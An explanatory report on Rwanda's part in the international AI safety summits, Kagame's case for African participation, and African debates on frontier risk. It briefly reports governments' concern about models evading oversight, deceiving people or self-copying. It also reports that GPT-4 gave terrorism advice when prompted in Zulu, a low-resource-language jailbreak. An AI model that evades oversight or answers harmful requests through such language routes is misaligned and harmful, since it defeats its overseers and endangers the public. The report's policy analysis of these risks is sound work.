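# Rwanda at the Bletchley and Seoul AI safety summits, and Paul Kagame's case for an African voice in AI governance

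## What Rwanda endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul

Rwanda is one of three African states, along with Kenya and Nigeria, that endorsed the founding text of the AI summit series. These intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). A government that endorses a summit text agrees to it politically but takes on no legal duty.

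Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, wants African states to help shape AI as well as use it. "Africa must not be just a market for AI but an active player," he told a continental AI summit in Kigali in April 2025, according to *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, a digest from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for information and communication technology (ICT) and innovation, travels to the global summits. She attended Bletchley, joined a ministers' panel in Paris (The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 2025), and spoke again in New Delhi.

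### Why Britain called the first summit, and whom it invited

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, agreed with President Biden in June 2023 to host an international summit on the risks of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had served as Sunak's representative for it, gave the fullest account of the motive in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

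Clifford's argument began with the rising cost of training AI models. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. He reasoned that more investment would make models more capable, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a new model would be able to do, and companies would by default release it to a very broad public. Governments therefore had to ask what powerful systems can do and who should have access to them, and how closely the systems' actions match their users' intentions. Clifford also counted bias, election interference and misinformation as safety matters, a broader definition than the summit's title might suggest.

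It is much less clear how the UK picked its guests. Clifford wrote before the event that there would be around 100 attendees, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations", as reported in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Clifford said that companies had to be building the most powerful models to be invited, but for states the government had referred only to "key countries". A UKTN contributor complained in *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* (2023) that little transparency followed about who that meant. When an MP asked the government to publish the invitation list, the minister's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described the kinds of people who had come and pointed to a list of organisations, but gave no selection criteria.

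There is no known public explanation for Rwanda's invitation, so any reason is a guess. The UK may have wanted to include more countries than earlier talks had. Many of those talks took place in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* describes as forums that exclude the Global South. Rwanda's readiness for AI may also have been a reason. The African technology outlet Condia noted in *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* that all three countries ranked among the ten African governments best prepared for AI. A national AI strategy cannot have been a requirement, because Rwanda had one but Nigeria and Kenya did not, as Quenum (2023) pointed out in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*.

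### The Bletchley Declaration

The countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first of the summit's two days. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official text published by the UK government, opens with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and other public goods, and with familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. It then turns to the safety risks of frontier AI, the subject for which Sunak had called the summit.

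That subject is frontier AI, which the governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included certain narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition sets no fixed level of computing power or skill, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. Agreeing on it took some negotiation, and Clifford told MPs that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the process began.

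The governments then warned that people might misuse the models on purpose, or that the models might escape control because their behaviour does not align with human intent. According to the Declaration, both are hard to guard against because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, so nobody can predict them well. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. The Declaration's best-known phrase describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. Rwanda and the other governments did not say how likely such harm was or when it might happen.

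The agenda that follows has two parts:

- Governments would identify the risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, keeping it current as capabilities grow.
- Each government would build its own risk-based policies. The Declaration mentions more transparency from private developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public-sector expertise and research.

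The policy half of the agenda allows approaches to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The heaviest responsibility falls on the developers of frontier systems, who should test and evaluate what they build. The government of a country without such developers could endorse all this while taking on little itself, and could truthfully say that the main responsibility lay with others.

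Only one substantive sentence mentions developing countries. In it, the governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. They committed no money, named no responsible body and set no deadline. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) separately announces an £80 million AI for Development programme, which the UK set up with Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and other partners to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. It also reports a concern that developing countries may lack the technology needed to build AI and still feel its effects strongly, but attributes this to "participants", so there is no way to tell whether Rwanda raised it.

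The Declaration is not binding. Its verbs are "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" and "welcome", and it has no procedure for ratification, monitoring or enforcement. The official text has no signatures. It ends with a list of 28 countries, including Rwanda, and the European Union, under the words "The countries represented were". "Signed" is shorthand common in the press (Condia and Quenum both used it), and officials used it too. Clifford told MPs that all 28 countries had signed. The Chair's Summary uses the more exact verb, "agreed". Countries could also join later, as New Zealand did in October 2024.

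### Rwanda's minister at Bletchley

The evidence for Ingabire's presence is mostly photographic. A Press Association picture, which accompanies World Politics Review's *Daily Review*, shows Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, greeting Ingabire at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Condia ran a group photograph that includes her. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has Rwanda under "Governments" but does not name the members of any delegation. In January 2024 a minister told Parliament that a more detailed list would follow "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

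No published record of what Ingabire said at the summit has turned up. Condia and Quenum both quoted the summit speech of Nigeria's minister, Bosun Tijani. The only words of Ingabire's in either report are about Rwanda's national AI policy of April 2023, and Condia did not present them as summit remarks. Ingabire may well have spoken in the first day's roundtables, which were closed. The closest statement found is from New Delhi in February 2026, when a moderator recalled the Bletchley process and asked whether a global compact on AI was possible. Ingabire answered that it was, provided it reflected different cultural and linguistic contexts, according to the transcript in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

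It is also unclear which sessions Ingabire attended on the second day, when the summit split into two tracks. Sunak chaired one for what Clifford called "like-minded countries", and Donelan chaired another to which ministers from all 28 countries were invited. In Donelan's track, ministers agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. Sunak's track produced a plan to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's track as ten countries, none of them African, along with the EU and a group of AI companies.

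Clifford explained that such testing is intrusive and requires shared values, a history of security cooperation and companies within the participants' own jurisdictions. He was answering a question about China; nobody on the committee asked about Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda in that exchange. For other states, the participants said they would share test results, where safe and appropriate, with countries where a model would be deployed. They would also look to support testing capacity "with developing country partners", as appropriate.

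### Two tiers at Seoul

The same division returned six months later in Seoul, but with a separate text for each group. South Korea and the UK hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders met virtually on the first day. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that they attended at the invitation of President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak. They agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety, and ministers from a larger group agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. All three texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

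The leaders' texts cover Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the United States and the EU. These are the same governments that took part in the Bletchley testing session, whose outcome the annex mentions. In the Declaration, the leaders supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In the annex, they said they would share information about models where appropriate, monitor safety incidents, build evaluations and data sets together, and work towards an international network "among key partners". Rwanda endorsed only the ministers' text, along with 26 other countries and the EU. Kenya and Nigeria are also listed there, but Brazil, China and Ireland, all on the Bletchley list, are not.

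The Ministerial Statement is longer than the leaders' Declaration, and parts of it are more specific than anything from Bletchley. Four of its safety passages directly concern governments.

In the first passage, the ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. It covers the deployment and use of models as well as their design, so it is relevant to a country that only imports AI. A neighbouring clause on credible external evaluations applies only to models "developed in our jurisdictions", so a state with no frontier developer has nothing to evaluate under it.

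The ministers also discussed thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them. They said this judgement might take into account what the model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards resist attack, how people might misuse it, and the wider system around it. Their leading example was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to identify thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

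The ministers also recognised a severe risk in models that might evade human oversight by circumventing their safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without human permission. This was more specific than the "issues of control" that governments had mentioned at Bletchley. Rwanda and the others that endorsed the Statement also noted that they needed more empirical data about highly autonomous systems.

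The ministers planned to share good practice and evaluation data sets and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They would do so through "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that allows countries without an institute to take part. They also recognised that testing methods must account for cultural and linguistic diversity, which matters where people use a model in a language its developers seldom test.

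The rest of the Statement deals with innovation and inclusivity, and its wording on development is firmer than at Bletchley. The ministers said they were committed to AI education and capacity-building, and recognised a need for more joint research and training with developing countries, but the Statement still includes no budget. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's press release, describes the outcome in rather stronger terms than the text does. Its headline claim is that 27 nations "commit to work together", and it calls them "signatories". The ministers themselves mostly wrote that they "recognize", "plan to" and "aim", and they opened by acknowledging their "different domestic capacities". Like the Declaration, the Statement contains no means of holding a government to any of this.

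Rwanda's representative in Seoul could not be identified. The best available record is *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It lists Rwanda as the only African state among the "main participants" in the ministers' sessions, but does not name its representative. The list is probably incomplete, since it omits Italy and the Netherlands, which both adopted the Statement. Kenya and Nigeria may therefore have attended too. The word "Ministers" in the text is not enough to show that Ingabire made the trip.

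### Rwanda's seat on the scientific panel

Rwanda's only continuing role from Bletchley is a seat on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report. Participants in the ministers' track agreed to support this scientific review, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The second full report followed in February 2026. Clifford had told MPs that governments would nominate experts, largely academics from outside government, so that all 28 countries could take part on equal terms.

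Rwanda's nominee is Crystal Rugege, managing director of the country's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), a technology-policy centre in the World Economic Forum's network. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel members includes Rugege in its July 2025 list. Rugege is somewhat closer to the government than the outside academic Clifford had in mind, because C4IR Rwanda and the ICT ministry together hosted the Kigali summit for the government. Kenya and Nigeria chose people even closer to the state, an official in the ICT ministry and an adviser to the minister.

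A nominee has modest powers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which were written for the first report and are due for review before later ones. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to bring members to consensus, and the chair decides if that fails. A member who still disagrees with the near-final version can have the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix. This lets a small country put an objection on the record without allies, but the main text does not change. The chair also decides the report's scope and picks the writers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a nominee cannot use it to press for funding or access to computing power. Under the July 2025 notice, members are also to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

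Rwanda kept its place for the second report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include it among the nominating countries and specify that the panel "provided technical feedback only", while the writing team and its chair had full discretion over the content. Rugege is also one of the 92 people credited as authors in the online record of Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States, which had a nominee on the July 2025 list, is no longer among the nominating countries. Bengio and the writing team limited the new edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the earlier report's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact.

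## The Rwandan government's case for taking part

Paul Kagame argued for an African role in AI in three speeches: at the Kigali summit in April 2025, the Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea, in November 2025, and the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in July 2026. He said little in them about the frontier risks at the centre of the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and he mentioned neither meeting. His reasons for sending a minister to Bletchley and Seoul can therefore only be inferred from his broader argument about who develops AI and who merely buys it.

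### Kagame's argument

Kagame told the Kigali summit that a few countries dominated technological development "for now", and that Africa must not be left behind, "once again playing catch-up". He thinks rivalry between states makes this worse. In Kigali he regretted that geopolitical competition was overshadowing AI, and in Geneva he said it diverts attention from how AI tools can speed up development. Poor countries outside the contest suffer from that distraction and have no prospect of winning.

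Kagame also assumes that AI is worth having and will arrive whatever African governments think of it. In Kigali he listed higher productivity, better-informed decisions and fewer human errors among its benefits. In Conakry he said that AI was "here to stay with us" and that he expected it to contribute 5% of Rwanda's GDP. The International Science Council (2026) reports that the ICT minister had announced a target of up to 6%. Kagame gave no date or method of calculation, so his figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

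Kagame said in Geneva that Africa would have the world's largest and fastest-growing workforce by 2050, and that talented people live everywhere but not all of them have the opportunity to use their talent. Africans make up only 4% of the global AI workforce, according to allAfrica's analysis of the Kigali summit.

Kagame also assumes that money and policy can remove what holds Africa back. In Conakry he blamed an "investment deficit" in digital infrastructure, skills and regulatory frameworks. In Kigali he said that entrepreneurs struggle to expand across borders because each country regulates differently.

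Kagame concluded that Africa must "adapt, cooperate and compete" because doing so is in its own interest. In his later Geneva speech, he said Africans were no longer satisfied to be "passive consumers of technology" and wanted to build and deploy it at scale. UNDP attributed a better-known line about Africa as "an active player" rather than a market to his Kigali speech, but it does not appear in the official text. The line may be a paraphrase, though he made much the same point in Geneva.

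The argument for attending the summits does not depend on Rwanda having an AI industry. A country that only imports AI is still affected by others' decisions about which languages a model handles well, where data centres go and what testing comes before release. Governments and companies are making those decisions now, and if Rwanda waited until it had its own developers, it would join after others had settled them. The summit texts impose no legal duties, and attending brings ministers into contact with investors and possible partners. Kagame has not made the case in these terms, but it follows fairly directly from his premises.

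The premise about the workforce is the easiest to doubt. A large, young population strengthens Africa's position if AI makes workers more productive, but becomes a problem if AI does the work those young people would have done. Kagame came closest to answering this in Conakry, where he said that science and technology were "not here to replace anyone" and that humanity had almost always been better off for technological progress. This appeal to history helps only if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

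Kagame's regret about rivalry is also in some tension with his call for Africa to compete. His answer seems to be integration, one of the three priorities he named in Kigali. African states would cooperate by harmonising their AI rules and raising money together, and their companies could then grow large enough to compete abroad.

### How much he says about safety

Safety comes up in all three speeches, but only briefly. In Kigali, Kagame acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about AI, especially over privacy and safety, then moved on to technology as a force for good. In his closing remarks, he also warned about AI in politics. He wanted investment in digital infrastructure, the workforce and continental integration.

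He was more dismissive in Conakry. After naming the future of work, privacy and safety as sources of uncertainty, he said some of it was "completely unjustified" and some was fear of the unknown. He did not say which worries he meant. The remark is in some tension with the Bletchley Declaration, which his government had endorsed two years earlier and which warned of catastrophic harm.

Kagame said the most about safety in his Geneva speech. He opened it with a commitment to make AI "safer, and more accessible", and he made accountability his third priority, after infrastructure and skills. He covered accountability in a single sentence, asking for governance that builds trust and transparency and does not divide countries further. Across the speeches, he did not discuss testing frontier models, their possible use in making weapons, or the loss of human control.

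This means that his case for taking part is mainly about access and investment, with safety as a condition. He may still think those risks are real. He told the Kigali summit that nobody can deploy AI without reliable power and high-speed internet, and for a government facing that constraint, exclusion is the more immediate danger.

### Ingabire and Nsengiyumva

Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, has said more than Kagame about how regulation would work. She told the Kigali summit that innovation and regulation must coexist, and that Rwanda had issued guidelines for the ethical use of AI across industries, allAfrica reported. She also described Rwanda's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under official supervision before general rules apply. The aim, she said, was "to test and learn while we are deploying", whereas ministers in the Seoul Ministerial Statement discussed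 identifying severe risks in advance. Her approach suits a government whose main experience is with particular applications in clinics, farms and schools, but it would help much less against a model that was dangerous before anyone in Rwanda had used it.

*Rwanda lauds Africa’s progress in bridging global AI gaps* (Birori, 2025) reports that about eight weeks after the Kigali summit, Ingabire praised the African Union's recent steps, centred on homegrown strategies, to close the gap with developed countries. Kagame takes the same position, though she sounded more satisfied with progress than he did in Conakry six months later.

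Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva has put the argument in terms of sovereignty. Whitehead (2026) reports in *A Market, Not a Participant* that in September 2026 he proposed three tests of whether a country is participating in the AI economy or is only a market for it. He had made a similar argument about finance that March, when he opened a financial technology forum in Kigali by urging African nations to take control of the digital infrastructure behind their financial systems, according to Nkurunziza (2026) in *Digital Sovereignty*. A country could attend every summit and still lack this kind of sovereignty if it rented all its computing power from abroad.

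### From Paris to Kigali and New Delhi

The government can point to a growing list of roles. Rwanda was one of seven African states that endorsed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the main text from Paris. The statement lists "the Kigali Summit" first among the coming milestones at which endorsers would follow up on their commitments. This gave Rwanda's own event a place in the international calendar, although it was not part of the AI summit series. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the founders of the platform for public-interest AI that the statement announced, but Rwanda was not.

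Rwanda hosted the Kigali summit on 3 and 4 April 2025 in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. allAfrica reported 2,000 delegates, while Focus Gaming News' *President Kagame tells Africa to embrace AI at global AI summit* (2025) reported over 1,000 from 45 nations, and UNDP wrote of "thousands".

People who followed the Kigali summit disagreed about how much such an event could do. In African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer at the health organisation PATH, valued seeing African leaders take over a conversation that the G7 countries had dominated. Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, asked whether Africa had the capacity to focus on AI while it still lacked basic telephone and electricity infrastructure. Kagame would probably accept much of Ndhlovu's point, since he also put infrastructure first. The dispute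 is over whether African governments should solve the basic problems before they deal with AI or do both at once. According to allAfrica, Kate Kallot, who runs a Nairobi data company, told the summit that importing computing power into Africa costs more than buying it in the United States. This suggests that waiting also does harm, because companies that cannot afford to train models at home send their data abroad.

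The Global AI Summit on Africa ended with the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The published list of signatories includes the African Union, Smart Africa and 52 African states, but not Tanzania or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two of Rwanda's four neighbours. In the preamble, the signatories referred to the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. This reference is the clearest link between Rwanda's global endorsements and its African diplomacy.

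The commitments that follow are mostly about building an industry:

- On skills and research, the signatories promised AI education at all levels and stronger PhD programmes. They also endorsed an African scientific panel to study the risks and opportunities of AI on the continent.
- On computing and data, they promised regional data centres, affordable access for universities and start-ups, and a framework for open African data sets.
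- On markets, they promised an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI and a shared sandbox under the continent's free-trade agreement.

The guiding principles include safeguards against harm, as well as privacy, transparency and human dignity. The document does not mention frontier models or testing them before release. The African scientific panel is the nearest equivalent to the international report commissioned at Bletchley, but the panel's remit includes economic impact as well as risk.

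### The $60 billion fund

The largest promise in the Africa Declaration is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. It would pay for infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. allAfrica reported that the fund is meant to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030.

No record of payments into the fund or list of contributors has been found. In Conakry, seven months after the summit, Kagame was still praising Smart Africa for "structuring" it. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) raised doubts about who would oversee the money and compared the target with Africa's overall infrastructure needs. The continent needs $130 billion to $170 billion a year for infrastructure of all kinds and falls short by $68 billion to $100 billion. The full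 $60 billion would be less than one year's shortfall, though the fund's founders never meant it to close the whole gap.

Two other funding plans are separate from the Kigali fund, so their totals are not evidence of progress on it. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP launched an initiative to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (eTrade for all, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). That November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed a $10 billion fund as the anchor for a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026).

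The best-documented funding from the Kigali summit is much smaller. Ingabire signed an agreement with the Gates Foundation for a Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which the foundation backed with $7.5 million over three years. The hub is meant to find promising AI tools in health, agriculture and education and help them reach more people.

### A working group at New Delhi

Rwanda took on a formal role in the summit series at New Delhi in February 2026. It co-chaired the working group on human capital with India and the Philippines, after co-hosting a preparatory forum in Kigali that January. The group's subject matches the priority Kagame gives to skills. Rwanda also helped prepare this summit, whereas its only documented part at Bletchley and Seoul was to attend and endorse. No announcement of a role for Rwanda in the next summit could be found.

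### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa, the alliance of African states whose board Kagame chairs, took most of 2025 to set up the Africa AI Council. Organisers announced the council in Rabat, Morocco, on 4 February and planned to name its 15 members at the Kigali summit (TechAfrica News, 2025). However, *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025) reports that Smart Africa's steering committee only approved the council's creation in Kigali. The members were named in November.

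According to the official announcement, allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) chose the council's members from more than 400 applications. Seven are ICT ministers, including Ingabire and the ministers of Kenya and Nigeria. The other eight come from outside government and include managers from Google, Microsoft and Orange, a Gates Foundation official and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria.

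The council is an advisory body meant to give "strategic, actionable recommendations" on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. The announcement gives it no power to spend money or make rules. News Ghana wrote in January 2026 that the council's structure and authority were still unclear. This was out of date on membership but fair on authority, because the announcement does not specify what happens when a government ignores a recommendation. The announcement also does not mention the $60 billion fund that News Ghana understood the council would oversee.

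For Rwanda the arrangement is favourable. Kagame chairs the board that established the council, and his minister sits on it.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

Kagame's most prominent role is co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026. He shares the post with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair.

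Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026) names all 44 founding members. Twenty-seven represent companies or investment firms, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft, James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta have no seat. Only eight members represent national governments, four of them African: Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Whitehead's *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) counts eight African seats by including members from outside government. At Bletchley, companies discussed model testing with ten governments, none of them African. On the commission, by contrast, Rwanda's president chairs meetings with some of the people who build and supply frontier AI.

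Those meetings can make only limited decisions. The members will gather once a year at ITU's summit and issue "calls to action", according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us*. Their three areas of work are public trust in AI, access to infrastructure and skills, and the use of AI on global problems. The trust area covers how much intervention responsible development requires and who should intervene. The *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* adds another subject close to Kagame's argument, which is how AI develops when a few hold most of the computing power and data.

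ITU says the commission's purpose is to go beyond dialogue and find practical ways forward. Benioff described it more modestly at the launch, as "a conversation" and "not a rulemaking body," according to KT Press' *I Thought I Needed a Break*.

Kagame defends such a body by pointing to the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO launched in 2010 and which he has co-chaired since its early days. He told the Geneva audience that it "actually delivered results" because every continent, Africa included, gained connectivity (allAfrica, *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation*, 2026). The precedent shows that a commission without legal powers can last and keep governments and companies talking. It is weaker evidence of results, since networks might well have spread as fast without the commission. Broadband was also an easier cause, because nearly every government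 and telecoms company wanted more of it.

Governments disagree much more about AI. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) predicted that the members would struggle to agree on concrete goals while states disagree widely on regulation, and that they might make the most progress in bringing AI to people without internet access. That would suit Kagame, whose first priority in Geneva was infrastructure. The first meeting produced a call for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical uses of AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). ITU reported no budget or deadline for this action.

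## Whether a seat brings influence, and over which agenda

Rwanda has gained many seats since Bletchley, but a government can attend every meeting without changing the text it endorses. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, think this is the usual position of African and other marginalised countries. A few governments and large technology companies control the computing infrastructure and do the leading research, so they also set the standards, and other countries have to adopt frameworks designed for different conditions. A sceptic could add that Rwanda's name on a declaration mainly helps the hosts, who can call the result global.

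Although the summits give small states little leverage, an absent government has even less, because it cannot object or suggest wording. Commentators still discuss why Britain and the United States refused to endorse the Paris statement, but hardly anyone outside the region would have noticed if Rwanda had refused.

### What the lists of endorsers show

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration. The table compares the declaration with the earlier texts, all of which the EU or its Commission also endorsed.

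| Text | Countries | African states | Treatment of AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | None | Support for AI safety institutes and links between them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | "Severe risks" from weapons and loss of human oversight, with a plan to identify thresholds |
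| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul, and more work on "information integrity" and transparency |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | Importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions |

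Kenya and Rwanda are the only African states to have endorsed a text at all four summits. Nigeria dropped out at New Delhi, and South Africa endorsed only the Paris statement. Africa's share of the endorsing countries rose only from 11% at Bletchley to 13% at New Delhi, although the continent has more than a quarter of the world's states.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the smaller groups. No African state joined the leaders' text at Seoul. Rwanda was not among the founders of the Paris platform for public-interest AI, although three other African states were. Rwanda's absence has no known public explanation and is a little surprising, because the AI Action Summit statement describes support for data, computing power, talent and financing, much of what Kagame wants for Africa.

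Very little of the wording in the summit statements can be traced to Rwanda. The clearest case is the Paris statement's mention of the Kigali summit, but it appears only in a list of events and involves no policy. A more substantial possibility is the New Delhi passage on human capital, in which governments "take note of" voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development. Rwanda was one of three chairs of the working group on that subject, but no record has been found of who wrote what. The Seoul ministers' call for testing that considers linguistic diversity also fits Ingabire's later remarks, but India, Indonesia or Kenya could equally have asked for it.

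### Kenya's place in the testing network

The network of AI safety institutes that leaders proposed at Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya joined as the only African member, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya was still the only African country when the UK AI Security Institute (2026) listed the ten members. Rwanda's lack of a safety institute cannot fully explain its absence from the network, because Kenya had none either. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found no dedicated institute anywhere in Africa.

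Membership matters because governments in the network can learn about risks that developers and other states would not volunteer. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) made this argument in criticising Africa's "exclusion" from the network's discussions. The paper overlooked Kenya's membership, but its argument holds for Rwanda.

It is less clear how much Kenya has gained. Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) calls Kenya's participation encouraging but says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems. The United States stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, according to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. Members later dropped "safety" from the network's name, making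 it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### The African debate on frontier risk

African researchers also disagree about whether the summits began with the right subject. Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, distinguishes what a model can do from what happens when an institution uses it. Safety institutes test whether a model can deceive people or help someone build a weapon. But a lender's scoring system may quietly deny informal workers credit, or a welfare office may automate its decisions and offer no appeal. A model could pass every frontier test and still cause those harms, because those harms depend on the courts, regulators and records around it.

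Orembo also cites language as an example. A UN scientific panel reported that translation systems had translated antibiotics as insecticides. Frontier tests rarely catch such mistakes because they rarely include the languages people use for these requests.

Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns, but objects to a testing effort that measures little else. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, quote the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu as saying, more bluntly, that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks access to electricity. A government that agrees will treat AI safety as something to address later. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa. This answers Elumelu well, but it supports Orembo's priorities better than Bletchley's. It does not show that a ministry in Kigali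 should spend time on biological weapons or loss of control.

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. The GDP threshold matters for small economies because OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far more than Rwanda's entire annual output. An AI-enabled disaster could therefore ruin the country without reaching OpenAI's financial threshold.

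Ireri and colleagues then treat risk as the meeting of a hazard, a vulnerability and people exposed to both. Two further conditions separate severe AI risks from ordinary dangers:

- Frontier AI must be necessary to magnify a danger that is already latent.
- The harm must arrive too quickly for a society's usual ways of coping.

For example, a cyberattack on a mobile-money system might qualify if it needed frontier AI to succeed and people lost access to their money before anyone could respond. Fragile, interdependent infrastructure makes such chains of failure more likely, and tests designed in richer countries may miss them.

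The argument is weaker for loss of control. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is unlikely to produce its own forms of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Unfamiliar African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere. This is still a reason to test models there, but every country that uses the models would benefit, and it is not obvious why African governments should pay for the testing.

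Much of the dispute is easier to settle when it concerns language. Wiaterek and colleagues report that users can get around a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data, and that GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. A laboratory that tested models in African languages could look for both dangerous answers and bad medical translations with much of the same staff and equipment.

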